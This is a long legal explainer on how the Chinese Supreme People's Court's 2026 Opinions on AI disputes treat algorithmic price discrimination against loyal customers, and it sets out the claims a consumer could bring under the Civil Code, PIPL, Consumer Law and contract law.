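# Disputes over algorithmic pricing under the Chinese Supreme People's Court's 2026 Opinions on AI cases

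## What the Opinions say about pricing algorithms, and what force they have

Algorithmic price discrimination is the use of data and algorithms to charge customers different prices for the same product. People in China call it "big data killing the familiar" (大数据杀熟) because loyal customers often pay more. On 7 September 2026 China's highest court, the Supreme People's Court (SPC), addressed the practice in the Opinions on Adjudicating Disputes Involving Artificial Intelligence in Accordance with the Law (the Opinions), which contain 24 articles of general guidance for lower courts. One sentence in the Opinions, the pricing provision, makes a business liable in tort (the law of civil wrongs) when it uses an algorithm to impose unreasonable differences in price or other terms and so causes harm.

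Older Chinese statutes already covered much of what that sentence does. How much it helps someone who has overpaid depends on its exact wording and on how much authority the Opinions have with the judge hearing the case.

### How one product comes to have several prices

To charge each customer the most they will pay, a seller must first estimate that amount, mostly from how the customer uses its app. *应对多层次的“大数据杀熟”规制体系*, by Xie (解), Duan (段) and colleagues at the law firm Han Kun, lists spending habits, interests, how often a person uses the platform and how dependent they are on it, all of which an algorithm turns into a profile. Frequency and dependence explain the popular name 大数据杀熟, because a traveller who has booked through one app for years is unlikely to check another, so the seller risks little by quoting them a higher price. In a newspaper investigation, *杀熟大数据为何屡禁不止* (2024), the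 investor Guo Tao described newer inputs, such as whether someone follows a brand on social media or has searched for the product before. Guo said some firms also go through contact lists and emails to work out a user's social circle.

Li (李, 2021) divides the process into three stages in *算法歧视消费者*: the seller collects data, chooses which offers to push to whom, then sets a personal price. At the second stage, a customer who never sees the cheaper offer pays more even if every listed price is the same for everybody. Li's distinction between hidden and open discrimination fits cases like this.

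The difference can therefore reach the buyer as a higher price, an extra fee or a missing coupon. The 2024 investigation collected complaints from customers. On 1 February, Mr Wang saw a 500 yuan discount on a tablet computer through his member account, while a relative's non-member account showed 650 yuan off at the same moment. Ms Yang left a ride-hailing app to answer a message, and when she returned within a minute, the fare had risen from 11 yuan to 13. Another user watched an air ticket rise in price for days, bought it for 610 yuan, and then saw it listed at 480. Wen (温) and Zhu (朱) (2025), in *从消费者权到个人信息保护*, describe a later variant in which platforms exclude regular customers from promotions or stop them from buying the discounted goods.

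These stories are uneven as evidence. Mr Wang compared two accounts at the same moment, which comes close to a controlled test. Fares and air ticket prices change with demand, so the two yuan in Ms Yang's case may have had nothing to do with who she was. Another story in the same investigation shows a customer benefiting. A Mr Yang went back to a ride app after years away, received a 9-yuan coupon and paid 3 yuan for a 12-yuan trip. Few people would complain about that coupon, but a regular passenger pays 12 yuan for the same trip. People in the trade still take precautions. *算法个性化定价规制的逻辑转换* (Wang 王, 2026) cites an innkeeper with more than ten guesthouse brands on the travel platform Ctrip, who says that Ctrip sets or changes their prices. When he books a room for his own travels, he usually compares prices on two phones.

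Economists do not regard all of this as harmful. Suppose two travellers want rooms at a hotel, and each room costs the hotel 200 yuan to provide. The first traveller would pay up to 500 yuan and the second up to 300. With a single price, the hotel does best at 500 yuan, where it lets one room and makes 300 yuan; at 300 it would let both rooms but make only 200. So the second traveller goes without. If the hotel can charge each traveller a different price, it lets both rooms and makes 400 yuan. But if a room costs only 50 yuan to provide, the best single price is 300 yuan, so both travellers get rooms and the first pays 200 yuan less than their maximum. Separate prices would then move that 200 yuan to the hotel, and nobody would gain a room.

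Jiao (焦, 2025) argues in *算法个性化定价的反垄断法立场与分析路径* that because the economic effect of personal pricing is ambiguous, competition authorities should judge it case by case and not ban it wholesale. Wang accepts that varied prices can widen the market, but describes the practice as one in which a seller who knows far more than the buyer systematically captures the buyer's benefit. On that view, the law has reasons to step in, chiefly transparency and fair dealing, whatever the effect on total welfare. The pricing provision leaves room for both positions, because the SPC attached liability only to unreasonable price differences.

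### The wording of the provision

The provision on pricing algorithms is in the second part of the Opinions, which covers torts (Articles 3 to 11). It is most likely Article 9, because Article 8 deals with injunctions that protect a person's name, likeness or reputation, and the SPC lists consumer rights next, before defective AI products and road accidents involving automated cars. 央视新闻's *最高法发文明确“AI换脸拟声”等案件裁判规则* (2026), a report by the state broadcaster, gave the text under the heading of consumer rights on the day of publication. In translation it reads: where, for the same good or service, an operator uses an algorithm to apply unreasonable differential treatment in the transaction price or other transaction terms, infringing the lawful rights and interests of others and causing damage, the people's court shall find, in accordance with law, that the operator bears the corresponding tort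 liability.

A claim has seven elements.

| Element | Chinese wording | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Same product | 同一商品或者服务 | The customers under comparison were dealing for the same good or service |
| Operator | 经营者 | A business that sells goods or services, including a platform when it sells or sets the price itself |
| Algorithm | 利用算法 | The operator used an algorithm to produce the difference |
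| Price or other terms | 交易价格等交易条件 | The difference lies in the price or in another term of the deal |
| Unreasonable differential treatment | 不合理的差别待遇 | The law does not accept the difference as justified |
| Infringed interest | 侵害他人合法权益 | The difference violates a right or interest that the law protects |
| Damage | 造成损害 | The violation caused a loss |

Some of this wording is broader than the document's title suggests. The SPC wrote "algorithm" here and "artificial intelligence" in the next sentence, on fake celebrity endorsements, so the wording should cover a simple rule that adds five per cent for frequent users as well as a model that learns from data. The phrase "or other terms" leaves the list open, so it could also cover a withheld coupon or a closed promotion. The SPC calls the injured party "others" here but "consumers" in the sentence on endorsements. A small shop that overpays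 for supplies through an online platform could at least argue that the text covers it, though the heading refers to consumers and a court may limit the sentence to them.

For the sixth element, the claimant has to name a legally protected interest that the price difference violated. A higher price alone is not enough, and the sentence does not identify any such interest. *以人为本智能向善* (2026), published in the SPC's own newspaper, 人民法院报 (People's Court Daily), links the provision to two consumer rights, the right to fair dealing and the right to know. Both come from older law. Because the final clause includes the words "in accordance with law", the judge has to look to a statute for the conditions and extent of liability. Unless a statute provides otherwise, Article 3 of the Opinions also requires proof that the operator was at fault.

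Short summaries often omit these conditions. *China's Top Court Issues First AI Judicial Ruling Guidance* (Lv, 2026), an English report, describes operators as liable for unreasonable differential treatment "that results in harm", but doesn't mention the same product or an infringed right. Even People's Court Daily leaves out the same-product condition when it restates the rule. Under the full text, a seller that quotes different prices for two room types has a defence that neither summary suggests.

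The sentence does not define "unreasonable" or list factors for judging it. The SPC did list factors in Article 6, which covers personal data in model training. There, it told judges deciding whether a developer stayed within a "reasonable scope" to weigh the purpose of the processing, the sensitivity of the data, and the uses that a person could have expected.

Zhou Jiahai, who heads the SPC's Research Office, explained the purpose at the press conference on 7 September. According to Liu (刘, 2026), in *最高法发布首部涉人工智能司法裁判规则文件*, Zhou was speaking of pricing algorithms and fake endorsements together when he said that nobody can expect every consumer to see through such practices, and that the law must act in time to protect them. The remark fits both practices, since in each the seller profits from something the buyer cannot see, but it does not help answer the harder question of which price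 differences a seller may keep.

Article 2, on basic principles, instructs courts to guard against and eliminate algorithmic discrimination, and to protect people's right to know and right to choose when a machine makes decisions about them (最高人民法院, *最高法发布《关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见》*, 2026). Setting a personal price is such a decision. The article also calls for a "tolerant and prudent" balance between protecting rights and developing the industry, under the principle of supporting innovation. A claimant cannot sue on these principles, but a judge who is unsure whether a price difference is unreasonable could cite Article 2 in support of either side.

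### A policy document for judges

As Zhao explains in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes*, the Opinions are a judicial policy document that guides courts in applying existing law. They create no new law but carry considerable practical authority. They are neither a statute, which the legislature makes, nor a formal judicial interpretation (司法解释), which the SPC issues to lay down how courts must apply a statute and which courts cite as law. The document number, Fa Fa [2026] No. 10, also indicates that the Opinions are not a formal interpretation, because those are numbered in a separate series, Fa Shi.

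A claimant therefore still has to base the lawsuit on a statute. The preamble names eight, including the Civil Code, the Law on the Protection of Consumer Rights and Interests (the Consumer Law) and the Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 (PIPL), which regulates automated decisions about individuals. It does not name the Anti-Monopoly Law, the Price Law or the E-Commerce Law, although all three are relevant to prices. The omission probably matters little, because the list ends with "and other relevant laws" and Article 2 calls on courts to deal with monopolies that rely on AI.

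The SPC chose the weaker form, a policy document, because it was quicker to produce and will be easier to replace, according to Supreme People's Court Monitor (2026), a specialist blog on the court. The SPC drafts its judicial interpretations slowly because it means them to last. But China has no general statute on AI, disputes were increasing, and the Communist Party's leadership had asked for rules. Tao Kaiyuan, a vice president of the SPC, said in the official release that the drafters had made full use of existing law and left blank the questions on which they could not find agreement.

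In 2025, the SPC set up a group to draft the Opinions. Senior staff of the Research Office led it, and the Third Civil Division, which handles intellectual property, contributed a large share. 人民法院报's *技术不是“免责牌”，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任* (2026) lists the group's sources as AI policy papers and statutes, questions from judges, the rules in collected cases, and foreign legislation and judgments. The group consulted local courts, industry, scholars and government departments. According to the blog Supreme People's Court Monitor, it did not consult the general public. That is normal for this type of document, but it means that industry could comment on pricing algorithms and ordinary customers could not. The departments probably included the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR), which enforces consumer, price and competition law, according to the same blog. That is an inference from the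 fact that the SPC and SAMR both sit on a joint body on intellectual property.

MLex's *China's top court drafts AI guidance, signals case-by-case approach to disputes* (2026) reported that Li Jian, the head of the Third Civil Division, spoke in March 2026 of a cautious, case-by-case approach. *China's supreme court drafts guidelines to tackle AI disputes* (Cao, 2026) reported that Tao confirmed the drafting at a press conference on 20 April. The text then went to the SPC's judicial committee, the court's highest decision-making body, whose members read it article by article and word by word. The changes the committee is known to have requested concerned the likenesses of dead people and crimes committed with AI. The drafters gave up on setting rules for whether AI-generated content can have copyright and whether developers may train models on other people's works without permission. They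 did address algorithmic pricing, so the SPC evidently thought the principle was settled enough to state, though not to define.

The SPC has several channels for getting the Opinions to the judges who decide individual cases. It addressed the Opinions to courts at every level. Judges who are unsure how to apply them can ask SPC judges through the Court Answers Platform. Supreme People's Court Monitor describes published answers on routine matters such as a wrongly named defendant. Judges can also search the People's Court Case Database, the SPC's selection of reference cases. Under Article 22 of the Opinions, courts are to make full use of the database to apply the law consistently. A higher court can take over a case from a lower court and try it itself if the case involves major interests or could set a rule.

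The first serious lawsuit over a pricing algorithm would be a good candidate for such a transfer. A reference case in which the court found one price difference reasonable and another unreasonable would probably help trial judges more than the provision does now. Li Jian said in March that the SPC intended to draw rules from individual rulings.

### Whether the provision adds anything

There is a good case that the Opinions' provision on pricing gives consumers no new protection. Article 24 of the PIPL, in force since 1 November 2021, already forbids unreasonable differential treatment in price and other terms when a business uses personal data to make automated decisions, and the SPC copied the statute's description of the prohibited conduct almost word for word. Wen and Zhu read Article 24 as direct legislation against the practice. The culture and tourism ministry has prohibited online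 travel companies from abusing data analysis in this way since October 2020, and Fang (方, 2026), in *用司法为人工智能系牢“安全带”*, points to national rules on recommendation algorithms that took effect in 2022.

Courts had also ruled on such pricing before the Opinions. HKU Business School's *算法孿生* recounts a 2021 case in which a court in Zhejiang province found for a "diamond member" of Ctrip who had paid twice the hotel's actual price for a room. *规则转译* (2026), an essay by the law professor Sun Haoliang in 法治日报 (Legal Daily), describes all of the Opinions as a translation of existing law into new settings. Sun means this as praise, but it also implies that the SPC did not build a separate body of rules.

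Defenders of the Opinions answer that the trouble lay in how courts applied the law. Zhao observes that Chinese courts have sometimes reached different outcomes in AI cases, and sees greater consistency as the purpose of the Opinions. Fang writes that without clear rules for judges, victims found it hard to enforce their rights or hold anyone responsible, and that courts now have a common standard that goes well beyond guidance from single cases. Both write about AI disputes in general, and neither cites two courts that disagreed over a pricing algorithm, so the value of consistency in pricing cases is plausible but undemonstrated.

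Still, the provision should make it much harder for a trial judge to dismiss a claim on the ground that price differences are a matter for regulators, or that sellers are free to set prices as they like. Operators could previously make both arguments, but the SPC now says that such conduct "shall" lead to tort liability once the elements are present. The provision also links compensation to the ban in Article 24 of the PIPL. Claimants previously had to find a basis for compensation outside that article.

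Restating the prohibition does less to address why claimants lose. Wen and Zhu, writing more than three years after Article 24 came into force, found that successful consumer claims were extremely rare, so the lack of a prohibition cannot have been the main obstacle. If consumers lost because they could not show what the algorithm had done, restating the prohibition does not help them.

A common standard may also favour the defendant, since courts could become consistent in rejecting claims. 央视新闻's *新闻1+1丨人工智能纠纷案件，有了裁判“标尺”！* (2026) summarises a programme on which Shen Weixing, who directs an institute on law and intelligent technology at Tsinghua University, said the main worry during the drafting was that rules would hold back innovation. Shen presented the fault requirement as a reassurance to industry, since a business without fault owes nothing. Fang, who is otherwise complimentary, concedes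 that the standard for finding fault in AI cases remains hard to apply.

Only judgments can settle that, and none has come to light. The SPC staff who drafted the Opinions have explained them to judges in a signed "understanding and application" article. But neither the blog Supreme People's Court Monitor, which carried entries into November 2026, nor the commentaries by Fang and Zhao mention a ruling that applies the pricing provision. Three months is a short time for a customer to notice an overcharge, sue and obtain a published judgment, so the lack of known rulings is weak evidence about how courts will treat such claims.

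## Choosing the legal claim

Suppose a traveller has used the same booking platform for eight years. She pays 580 yuan for a hotel room, while a colleague who books at the same minute with a new account pays 500 yuan for an identical room on the same night. She wants the 80 yuan back. The pricing provision supports her, but she has to base her claim on a statute. Her main options are an ordinary tort claim under the Civil Code, a claim under the PIPL, a claim under the Consumer Law, and a contract claim.

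| Claim | What she must prove | Who proves fault | What she can win |
|---|---|---|---|
| General tort (Civil Code, Article 1165) | The business infringed a protected interest through its fault and so caused her loss | The consumer | Her loss, here probably 80 yuan |
| PIPL (Articles 24 and 69) | The business used her personal data to set the price automatically, the difference was unreasonable, and it caused her loss | The business, which must show that it was not at fault | Her loss or the business's gain; if neither is clear, a sum that the court sets |
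| Consumer Law (Articles 8 and 10) | She bought for personal use, and the business infringed her right to information or fair dealing and caused her loss | The consumer | Her loss, plus punitive damages if she proves fraud |
| Contract (Civil Code, Article 577) | The business made a promise about the price and broke it | Nobody, since the breach is enough | The gap between the promised price and the price she paid |

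These claims overlap. A consumer right can serve as the protected interest in a tort claim, and Article 186 of the Civil Code lets a person choose between contract and tort when a breach of contract harms their property. The column on fault probably matters most for someone who cannot see inside the platform's systems.

### An ordinary tort claim

Zhao sets out the three rules on fault in Chinese tort law. Under fault liability, the ordinary rule, the claimant must prove that the defendant was at fault, meaning that it acted deliberately or carelessly. Under presumed fault, the defendant is liable unless it proves that it was not at fault. Under no-fault liability, the defendant is liable however careful it was. The last two apply only where a statute provides for them.

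Article 3 of the Opinions applies this scheme to AI. A court must apply fault liability, under Article 1165(1) of the Civil Code, unless a statute expressly provides for presumed fault or no-fault liability. According to People's Daily, the SPC reasoned that heavy liability at an early stage of the technology could discourage innovation. That reason fits pricing algorithms rather poorly. Li cites 2018 press reports that accused Didi and Ctrip of charging regular customers more, so the practice was hardly new in 2026.

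The newer part of Article 3 lists factors for judging whether a party was at fault, and how seriously. According to the official text, courts should consider the setting in which the AI operates, its degree of autonomy, the transparency of the technology and information, and the potential risk and its reach. When judging developers and providers, courts also consider what those parties did to prevent harm and what was technically possible. When judging users of AI, courts consider how far the users could foresee and control the damage. In a pricing case, the "user" would presumably be the business that runs the tool, and a platform that built its own system would be both developer and user.

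The SPC wrote the list for all kinds of AI, so applying it to prices takes some guesswork. Autonomy will probably cause the most argument. If employees wrote a rule that adds five per cent for frequent users, the business acted deliberately and the code is evidence of that. If a model learned from past bookings that repeat customers tolerate higher prices, the platform may plead that nobody decided to charge them more. But somebody chose the model's goal and inputs. Li describes ride-hailing software that treats frequent use as a sign of loyalty and puts loyal passengers in the group that pays more. A business that feeds booking frequency into a model and sets it to maximise revenue can foresee that result without understanding how the model works.

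Prevention is easier to judge. Before each release, the platform could make the same booking through an old account and a new one and compare the prices. This check takes little effort, so a platform that never ran it looks careless. The reach of the harm also weighs against the platform, since a small loss of 80 yuan per booking comes to 80 million yuan over a million bookings. On transparency, a platform that tells customers their history affects the price has at least given them a reason to look elsewhere. If its own staff cannot explain a price, the platform has released a tool that it cannot check. As for the setting, a court might expect more care over the price of urgent medicine than over the price of a cinema ticket.

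Article 1165 helps the traveller because it covers carelessness as well as intent. Li, discussing European rules, warned that a test of discriminatory intent is hard to satisfy because an algorithm trained on skewed records reproduces the skew without anyone intending it. Fang also reads the Opinions as stopping businesses from using "technological neutrality" to avoid responsibility.

Even so, a tort claim can fail before the court reaches fault. Li recounts the case of Liu Quan, who sued the company behind the food delivery platform Meituan in tort and lost on appeal in a case numbered 2019. Liu complained that the company had infringed his rights to information and fair dealing by charging him different prices for two orders of the same food from the same restaurant to the same address. He had placed the orders at different times, and the appeal court accepted that the company adjusted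 delivery fees to the volume of orders on the platform. It held that this was normal business and not a tort, so who had to prove fault did not affect the outcome. Liu would probably lose under the pricing provision too, because the court found an ordinary commercial reason for the price difference.

### A claim under the Personal Information Protection Law

The traveller has a stronger case on fault if she can show that the business used her own data to set the price. Article 24 of the PIPL bans unreasonable price differences and requires a business to keep its automated decisions transparent and their outcomes fair. Article 73 defines automated decision-making as using a computer program to analyse a person's habits, interests, or financial, health or credit status and then make a decision. Wen and Zhu prefer the PIPL route to the traditional consumer-rights route because algorithmic price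 discrimination depends on obtaining and using personal data, so control over the data can prevent the overcharge.

Article 24 also requires a business that sends people personalised marketing to offer either an option that ignores their personal traits or an easy way to refuse. If an automated decision has a major effect on a person's rights and interests, the article lets that person demand an explanation and refuse a decision made by machine alone. An extra 80 yuan on a hotel room is unlikely to count as a major effect, but a mortgage rate set for the individual borrower might.

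Article 24 does not cover much of pricing. A fare that rises for everybody when it rains reflects demand, not an analysis of any individual. A company that overpays for supplies cannot use the article either, because the PIPL protects only natural persons. A customer's phone model, booking history or length of membership, however, is personal information once the platform can link it to an identifiable customer. The privacy policy that the traveller accepted eight years ago should not defeat her claim, because the ban on unreasonable price differences has no exception for consent.

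Under Article 69, a handler that infringes someone's personal information rights and interests through its handling of personal information, and causes damage, must pay damages unless it proves that it was not at fault. A handler is an organisation or person that decides for itself why and how to use the data. The court measures damages by the individual's loss or the handler's gain, and sets a sum according to the circumstances if both are hard to determine.

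Suppose the platform installs an update to its pricing model on a Friday that raises prices for long-standing members, the traveller books on Saturday, and staff notice the increase on Monday. Under fault liability, she has to persuade the court that the platform should have tested the update more carefully, although she has never seen its testing records. Under presumed fault, the platform has to show that its testing was adequate. If neither side produces evidence about the testing, she may well lose under fault liability, but she wins under presumed fault.

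The presumption covers only fault. She still has to prove that the platform used her data, that the price difference was unreasonable and that it cost her money, which will often be harder to prove than fault. A court that has already found that the platform deliberately and unreasonably charged loyal customers more will hardly need the presumption to find fault. The presumption matters mainly when the business blames an error, a self-learning model or an outside supplier.

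### Whether presumed fault covers an overcharge

The pricing provision makes the operator bear "corresponding tort liability" but does not specify a fault rule. Under Article 3, the judge must therefore determine whether a statute expressly provides for a rule other than ordinary fault. Article 69 does so for infringements of personal information rights and interests, but it is hard to say whether overcharging someone by 80 yuan is such an infringement.

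The opening of Article 3 favours the consumer. Before stating the default, it tells courts to accurately apply the Civil Code, the PIPL, the Product Quality Law and the Road Traffic Safety Law. The last two depart from ordinary fault liability for manufacturers of defective products and for drivers who hit pedestrians. The obvious departure in the PIPL is Article 69, which presumes fault in personal data cases. Given this choice of statutes, the SPC likely had Article 69 in mind when it left room for exceptions, though it did not explain the choice.

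The overlap between the pricing provision and Article 24 of the PIPL also supports applying Article 69's presumption of fault to pricing claims. If a business used personal data to set different prices, its conduct falls under both provisions, and it would be odd for the presumption to cover the rest of the PIPL but not one of its best-known prohibitions. According to People's Court Daily, the drafters told the SPC's judicial committee that different uses of AI call for different fault rules, as the statutes provide. Sun similarly argues that applying ordinary fault to every AI case would be as much of a mistake as applying no-fault liability to all of them. Neither the drafters nor Sun was discussing prices in particular.

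A platform could reasonably argue that Article 69 does not cover the traveller's claim, because the article protects personal information rights and interests and her complaint is about money. She might object only to the price, and not to the platform knowing her booking history. The structure of the Opinions gives this argument some support, because the SPC dealt with personal information in Article 6 and put pricing under consumer rights. Article 3 also requires an *express* statutory exception, and no statute expressly presumes fault for unfair prices as such. The SPC could have added a clause presuming fault in pricing cases if it had wanted one.

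The policy of Article 3 also helps the platform, since presumed fault exposes a business to liability whenever its records are poor. The pricing provision also covers algorithms that use no personal data, to which Article 69 cannot apply. If Article 69 applied to the algorithms that do use it, courts would have to apply two fault rules under the same sentence of the Opinions.

That last objection is weaker than it looks. Under the phrase "corresponding tort liability", the judge applies whichever statute fits the facts, so different facts can lead to different fault rules. The argument about money is also too broad. The legislature placed the ban on unreasonable price differences inside the PIPL, which suggests that it regarded freedom from such treatment as an interest the law protects when a business handles someone's data. Article 69 measures damages partly by financial loss, so a financial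 complaint can fall under it.

The consumer probably benefits from presumed fault if she sues under the PIPL and shows that her personal data helped set the price. If she relies only on the Civil Code or her consumer rights, or if the algorithm used no personal data, she has to prove fault. This reading is an inference, and the SPC's guiding cases, which guide the lower courts, do not seem to settle the point. *China's Supreme Court releases six Guiding Cases on data rights*, by the law firm CMS, describes six such cases from August 2025. Their subjects include personal information and unauthorised data collection, but not pricing.

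A careful claimant would therefore plead the PIPL expressly and ask for the presumption of fault, but still bring any evidence she has that the platform was careless. If she cites only the pricing provision, the platform can argue that Article 3 leaves her under the ordinary rule, which requires her to prove fault.

### Consumer rights and search results

The Consumer Law protects people who buy for their daily needs, so a shop that overpays for stock has no claim under it. Two of its rights are relevant to personalized prices. Article 8 gives consumers the right to know the true facts about what they buy, including the price, which they may ask for. Article 10 gives them the right to fair dealing, which includes a reasonable price.

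Neither fits perfectly. The platform told the traveller that her room cost 580 yuan, but not that her history had raised the price or that somebody else was paying 500. She can argue that a price set for her alone is not the "true" price of the room unless the platform explains it. Li reports that in practice the algorithm tends to count as a business tool, not as part of the goods that consumers have a right to know about, and that operators also plead trade secrecy. The pricing provision may weaken that defence, since the SPC now accepts that algorithmic pricing can itself infringe customers' rights.

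Fair dealing seems the stronger ground, but it also has a gap. If most nearby hotels charge 600 yuan, 580 is arguably a reasonable price even though the colleague paid less. The Consumer Law's 2024 implementing regulations narrow that gap by restricting undisclosed price differences between customers on the same terms. Guangdong province took a similar approach in a consumer regulation, reported by Southern Metropolis Daily in August 2026, that treats such differences as a matter of fair dealing.

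The Consumer Law gives the traveller no presumption of fault that covers pricing, so the default in Article 3 applies to a tort claim based on these rights. The advantage of using the Consumer Law is that she can seek punitive damages if she proves fraud. It also suits cases in which personal data played no part, or in which she cannot show that it did. For example, a platform might quote all users one price in its app and another on its website.

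Article 18 of the E-Commerce Law requires an online business that tailors search results to a consumer's interests or habits to also offer that consumer results that ignore personal traits. The rule covers search results and does not forbid personal prices. If the traveller's personalised list leaves out the 500-yuan offer and the platform gives her no way to see an untailored list, she can argue that the breach deprived her of the chance to pay 500. If both lists would have shown her a price of 580 yuan, Article 18 is of little help, and she has to rely on the PIPL or fair dealing instead.

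Li, writing before the PIPL, thought existing law left consumers with too little choice after they first signed up. People accept the data terms because they can't use the service otherwise, and by the time they suspect unfair treatment, they can no longer refuse. Li proposed a right to opt out of personalised decisions at any time. The PIPL's rule on marketing grants part of that by letting customers refuse tailored promotions. But unless a decision has a major effect on a customer, the law gives her no general right to demand a price set without her data.

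### A promise about the price

Contract law is the simplest route for a customer who was promised a fixed discount or the lowest price, as platform members often are. If the traveller's membership promised ten per cent off the public price, and the public price was 500 yuan, she should have paid 450. She can claim 130 yuan, which is more than the difference between her price and her colleague's. Under Article 577 of the Civil Code, a party that fails to perform is liable without proof of fault, so she does not have to show that an algorithm existed or what data it used. She should read the membership terms and save a copy before considering a more ambitious claim.

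Without such a promise, contract law mostly favours the platform, because she accepted its quote of 580 yuan. Article 148 lets a party who entered a contract because of deception ask a court to cancel it, but a plain quote contains no false statement. She would have to argue that the platform had a duty to disclose how it reached the figure. Article 151 allows cancellation where one side exploited the other's distress or lack of judgment and the bargain was clearly unfair from the start. An overcharge of 16 per cent on a hotel room is unlikely to qualify. Even if a court cancelled the contract, it would need to put a value on her stay, because she has already used the room.

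### Whom to sue

The pricing provision imposes liability on the operator that uses the algorithm, so the traveller should start with whoever set the 580 yuan price. This is often the platform, even though a hotel supplies the room. That platform usually also holds the customer data, which makes it the handler under the PIPL. The "diamond member" in the 2021 Zhejiang case brought the complaint against Ctrip, not the hotel.

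If the hotel set the price itself, perhaps with a tool that the platform provides, the hotel is the primary defendant, but the platform may share liability. Under Article 38 of the E-Commerce Law, a platform that knows or should know that a merchant is infringing consumers' rights, and fails to take the necessary measures, is liable together with the merchant, so the consumer can recover the whole sum from either. Article 1197 of the Civil Code has a similar rule for online services whose users infringe other people's rights. People's Court Daily reports that the judicial committee does not rule out applying Article 1197 to AI providers that ignore obvious infringements, on the ground that companies that take the profits must also take responsibility. The committee was discussing generative AI, so applying its remark to a pricing tool is an analogy. Travellers can complain to the platform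 in writing for free, and doing so makes it much harder for the platform to deny later that it knew about the infringement.

She may also not know who legally owns the hotel. Article 44 of the Consumer Law lets her claim against the platform if it cannot give her the merchant's real name, address and working contact details.

A software supplier is the hardest party to claim against. It has no contract with the traveller and sold her nothing, so it doesn't easily count as an "operator". Whether it is a handler under the PIPL depends on who made the decisions about her data. A supplier that only runs calculations on the hotel's instructions is a contractor, so the presumption in Article 69, which applies to handlers, doesn't cover it. If it decides jointly with the hotel which data to use and for what purpose, Article 20 makes both of them handlers, and each can owe her the full amount. A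 supplier that pools guests' histories from many hotels to estimate what each guest will pay comes close to being a joint handler.

She could still sue the supplier for ordinary fault. Article 2 of the Opinions tells courts to divide liability reasonably among developers, providers and users, which Fang takes to mean according to each party's technical control and degree of fault. Liu reports that Li Jian of the SPC's Third Civil Division said courts in copyright cases should consider who fed in the training data, who took precautions and who profited. The same questions make sense for a pricing tool. A supplier would have a weak defence if it advertised its product as a way to charge loyal guests more, but a good one if it sold a neutral forecasting tool that the hotel then loaded with membership data. Product liability, which can apply without fault, probably doesn't help her, because Sun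 describes it as the regime for AI in physical goods such as self-driving cars.

When several businesses separately contribute to one loss, Article 1172 of the Civil Code makes each liable in proportion to its responsibility, or equally if the court cannot determine their shares. Shen cited this rule when discussing assisted driving, but it applies to torts generally. If a court held the hotel and the supplier equally responsible for the traveller's 80 yuan loss, she would have to collect 40 yuan from each. Where the law allows it, she would do better to sue one defendant for the whole sum and leave the businesses to settle their shares under their own contracts.

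## Deciding whether a price difference is unreasonable

The traveller who paid 580 yuan for a room that her colleague booked for 500 still has to persuade a judge that the difference was unreasonable. The Opinions do not define "unreasonable", but regulators have been writing rules about algorithmic prices since 2020. A judge who must decide "in accordance with law" will probably turn to those rules.

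Taken together, the rules suggest five questions:

1. Did both customers buy the same product?
2. Did they buy it on equal conditions?
3. What caused the difference in price?
4. Did the customer who paid more know about the difference?
5. Does the business have an accepted reason for it?

The SPC has not adopted this list, and a judge might well merge the second question with the third. Asking the questions in this order still saves effort, because nobody needs to examine the algorithm if the two travellers booked different rooms.

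### Where the criteria come from

The most useful text is Article 9 of the State Council's *Implementation Regulations on the Law of the People's Republic of China* (2024), which fill in the details of the Consumer Law. Its second paragraph bars a business from charging consumers different prices for the same product on equal terms without their knowledge. The article applies to every business that sells to consumers and does not mention algorithms or personal data, so a breach does not depend on either.

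In December 2025, the National Development and Reform Commission (the state planning agency), SAMR and the Cyberspace Administration applied that ban to online platforms in the Internet Platform Price Behaviour Rules (the platform pricing rules). PPC Land's *China mandates new rules targeting platform pricing and behavioral tracking compliance* quotes Article 15, which forbids platforms and their merchants to breach Article 9 "by using data, algorithms, platform rules, and other means". An April 2026 report from the news site Huanqiu describes this as the first express ban on big data price discrimination in a departmental regulation (a rule made by ministries).

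Allen & Gledhill's *China's new internet platform pricing rules* explains that the rules apply to platforms and, by analogy, to businesses that sell through their own websites, and that "pricing conduct" includes subsidies. A coupon is a subsidy to the buyer, so a platform cannot avoid the rules by showing everyone the same list price and varying the coupons.

The other texts belong to competition law and concern businesses with a dominant position, meaning enough market power that the Anti-Monopoly Law places special duties on them. The State Council's Anti-Monopoly Commission issued the Anti-Monopoly Guidelines for the Platform Economy (the platform guidelines) in 2021. SAMR's current rules on abuse of dominance date from 2023, according to a comparison by Han Kun. Bird & Bird's *China TMT* reports that SAMR then sought comments on a third text, the Antitrust Compliance Guidelines for Internet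 Platforms (the compliance guidelines).

| Text | Date | Who has to follow it | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 regulations, Article 9 | Issued 15 March 2024, in force 1 July 2024 | Every business that sells to consumers | No different prices under the same conditions without the consumer's knowledge |
| Platform pricing rules, Article 15 | Issued 20 December 2025, in force 10 April 2026 | Platforms and their merchants | No breach of Article 9 through data, algorithms or platform rules |
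| Platform guidelines, Article 17 | Issued 7 February 2021 | Dominant platform businesses | No different treatment under equal conditions without a proper reason |
| Rules on abuse of dominance | Issued 10 March 2023, in force 15 April 2023 | Any dominant business | The same standard, for all industries |
| Compliance guidelines, Articles 15 and 16 | Out for comment 15 November 2025 | Nobody, since SAMR offers them as advice | Examples of risky pricing, with good and bad reasons |

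A court should borrow from the competition texts with some care. If a reason is good enough for a dominant platform, a small hotel chain can normally rely on it too. But a small seller may also be free to do things that a dominant platform may not, because its customers can leave more easily. Article 9 removes much of this distinction, but only for price differences that the consumer did not know about. Competition law also has its own purpose, so a discount that helps competition by drawing customers away from a rival may still treat existing customers unfairly.

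### The same product on equal conditions

It is usually easy to tell whether two customers were offered the same product. A room with a sea view differs from one over the car park, and a ticket that can be cancelled differs from one that cannot. The question is harder when the seller invents a difference. Suppose a platform offers regular customers a "preferred guest room" at 580 yuan and new customers a "standard room" at 500, but the rooms are identical. The label should not justify the higher price. If the preferred room comes with a breakfast worth 20 yuan, the breakfast accounts for 20 yuan of the 80-yuan difference, and the platform still has to explain the other 60.

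Article 9 does not define equal conditions, but Article 17 of the platform guidelines does. Customers are on equal conditions if they do not differ in ways that materially affect the deal, such as in security, cost, credit standing, place in the supply chain or duration. For example, a buyer in a remote village costs more to supply. A customer with a poor repayment record is a greater risk to a firm that rents out cameras without a deposit. A travel agency that buys fifty rooms for resale is at a different point in the supply chain from a tourist who buys one.

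The same article then lists differences that do not make conditions unequal: differences in the private information, transaction history, personal preferences and consumption habits that the platform obtained in earlier dealings. The platform therefore cannot use its most obvious defence against the traveller, that she has booked there for eight years and her colleague has not.

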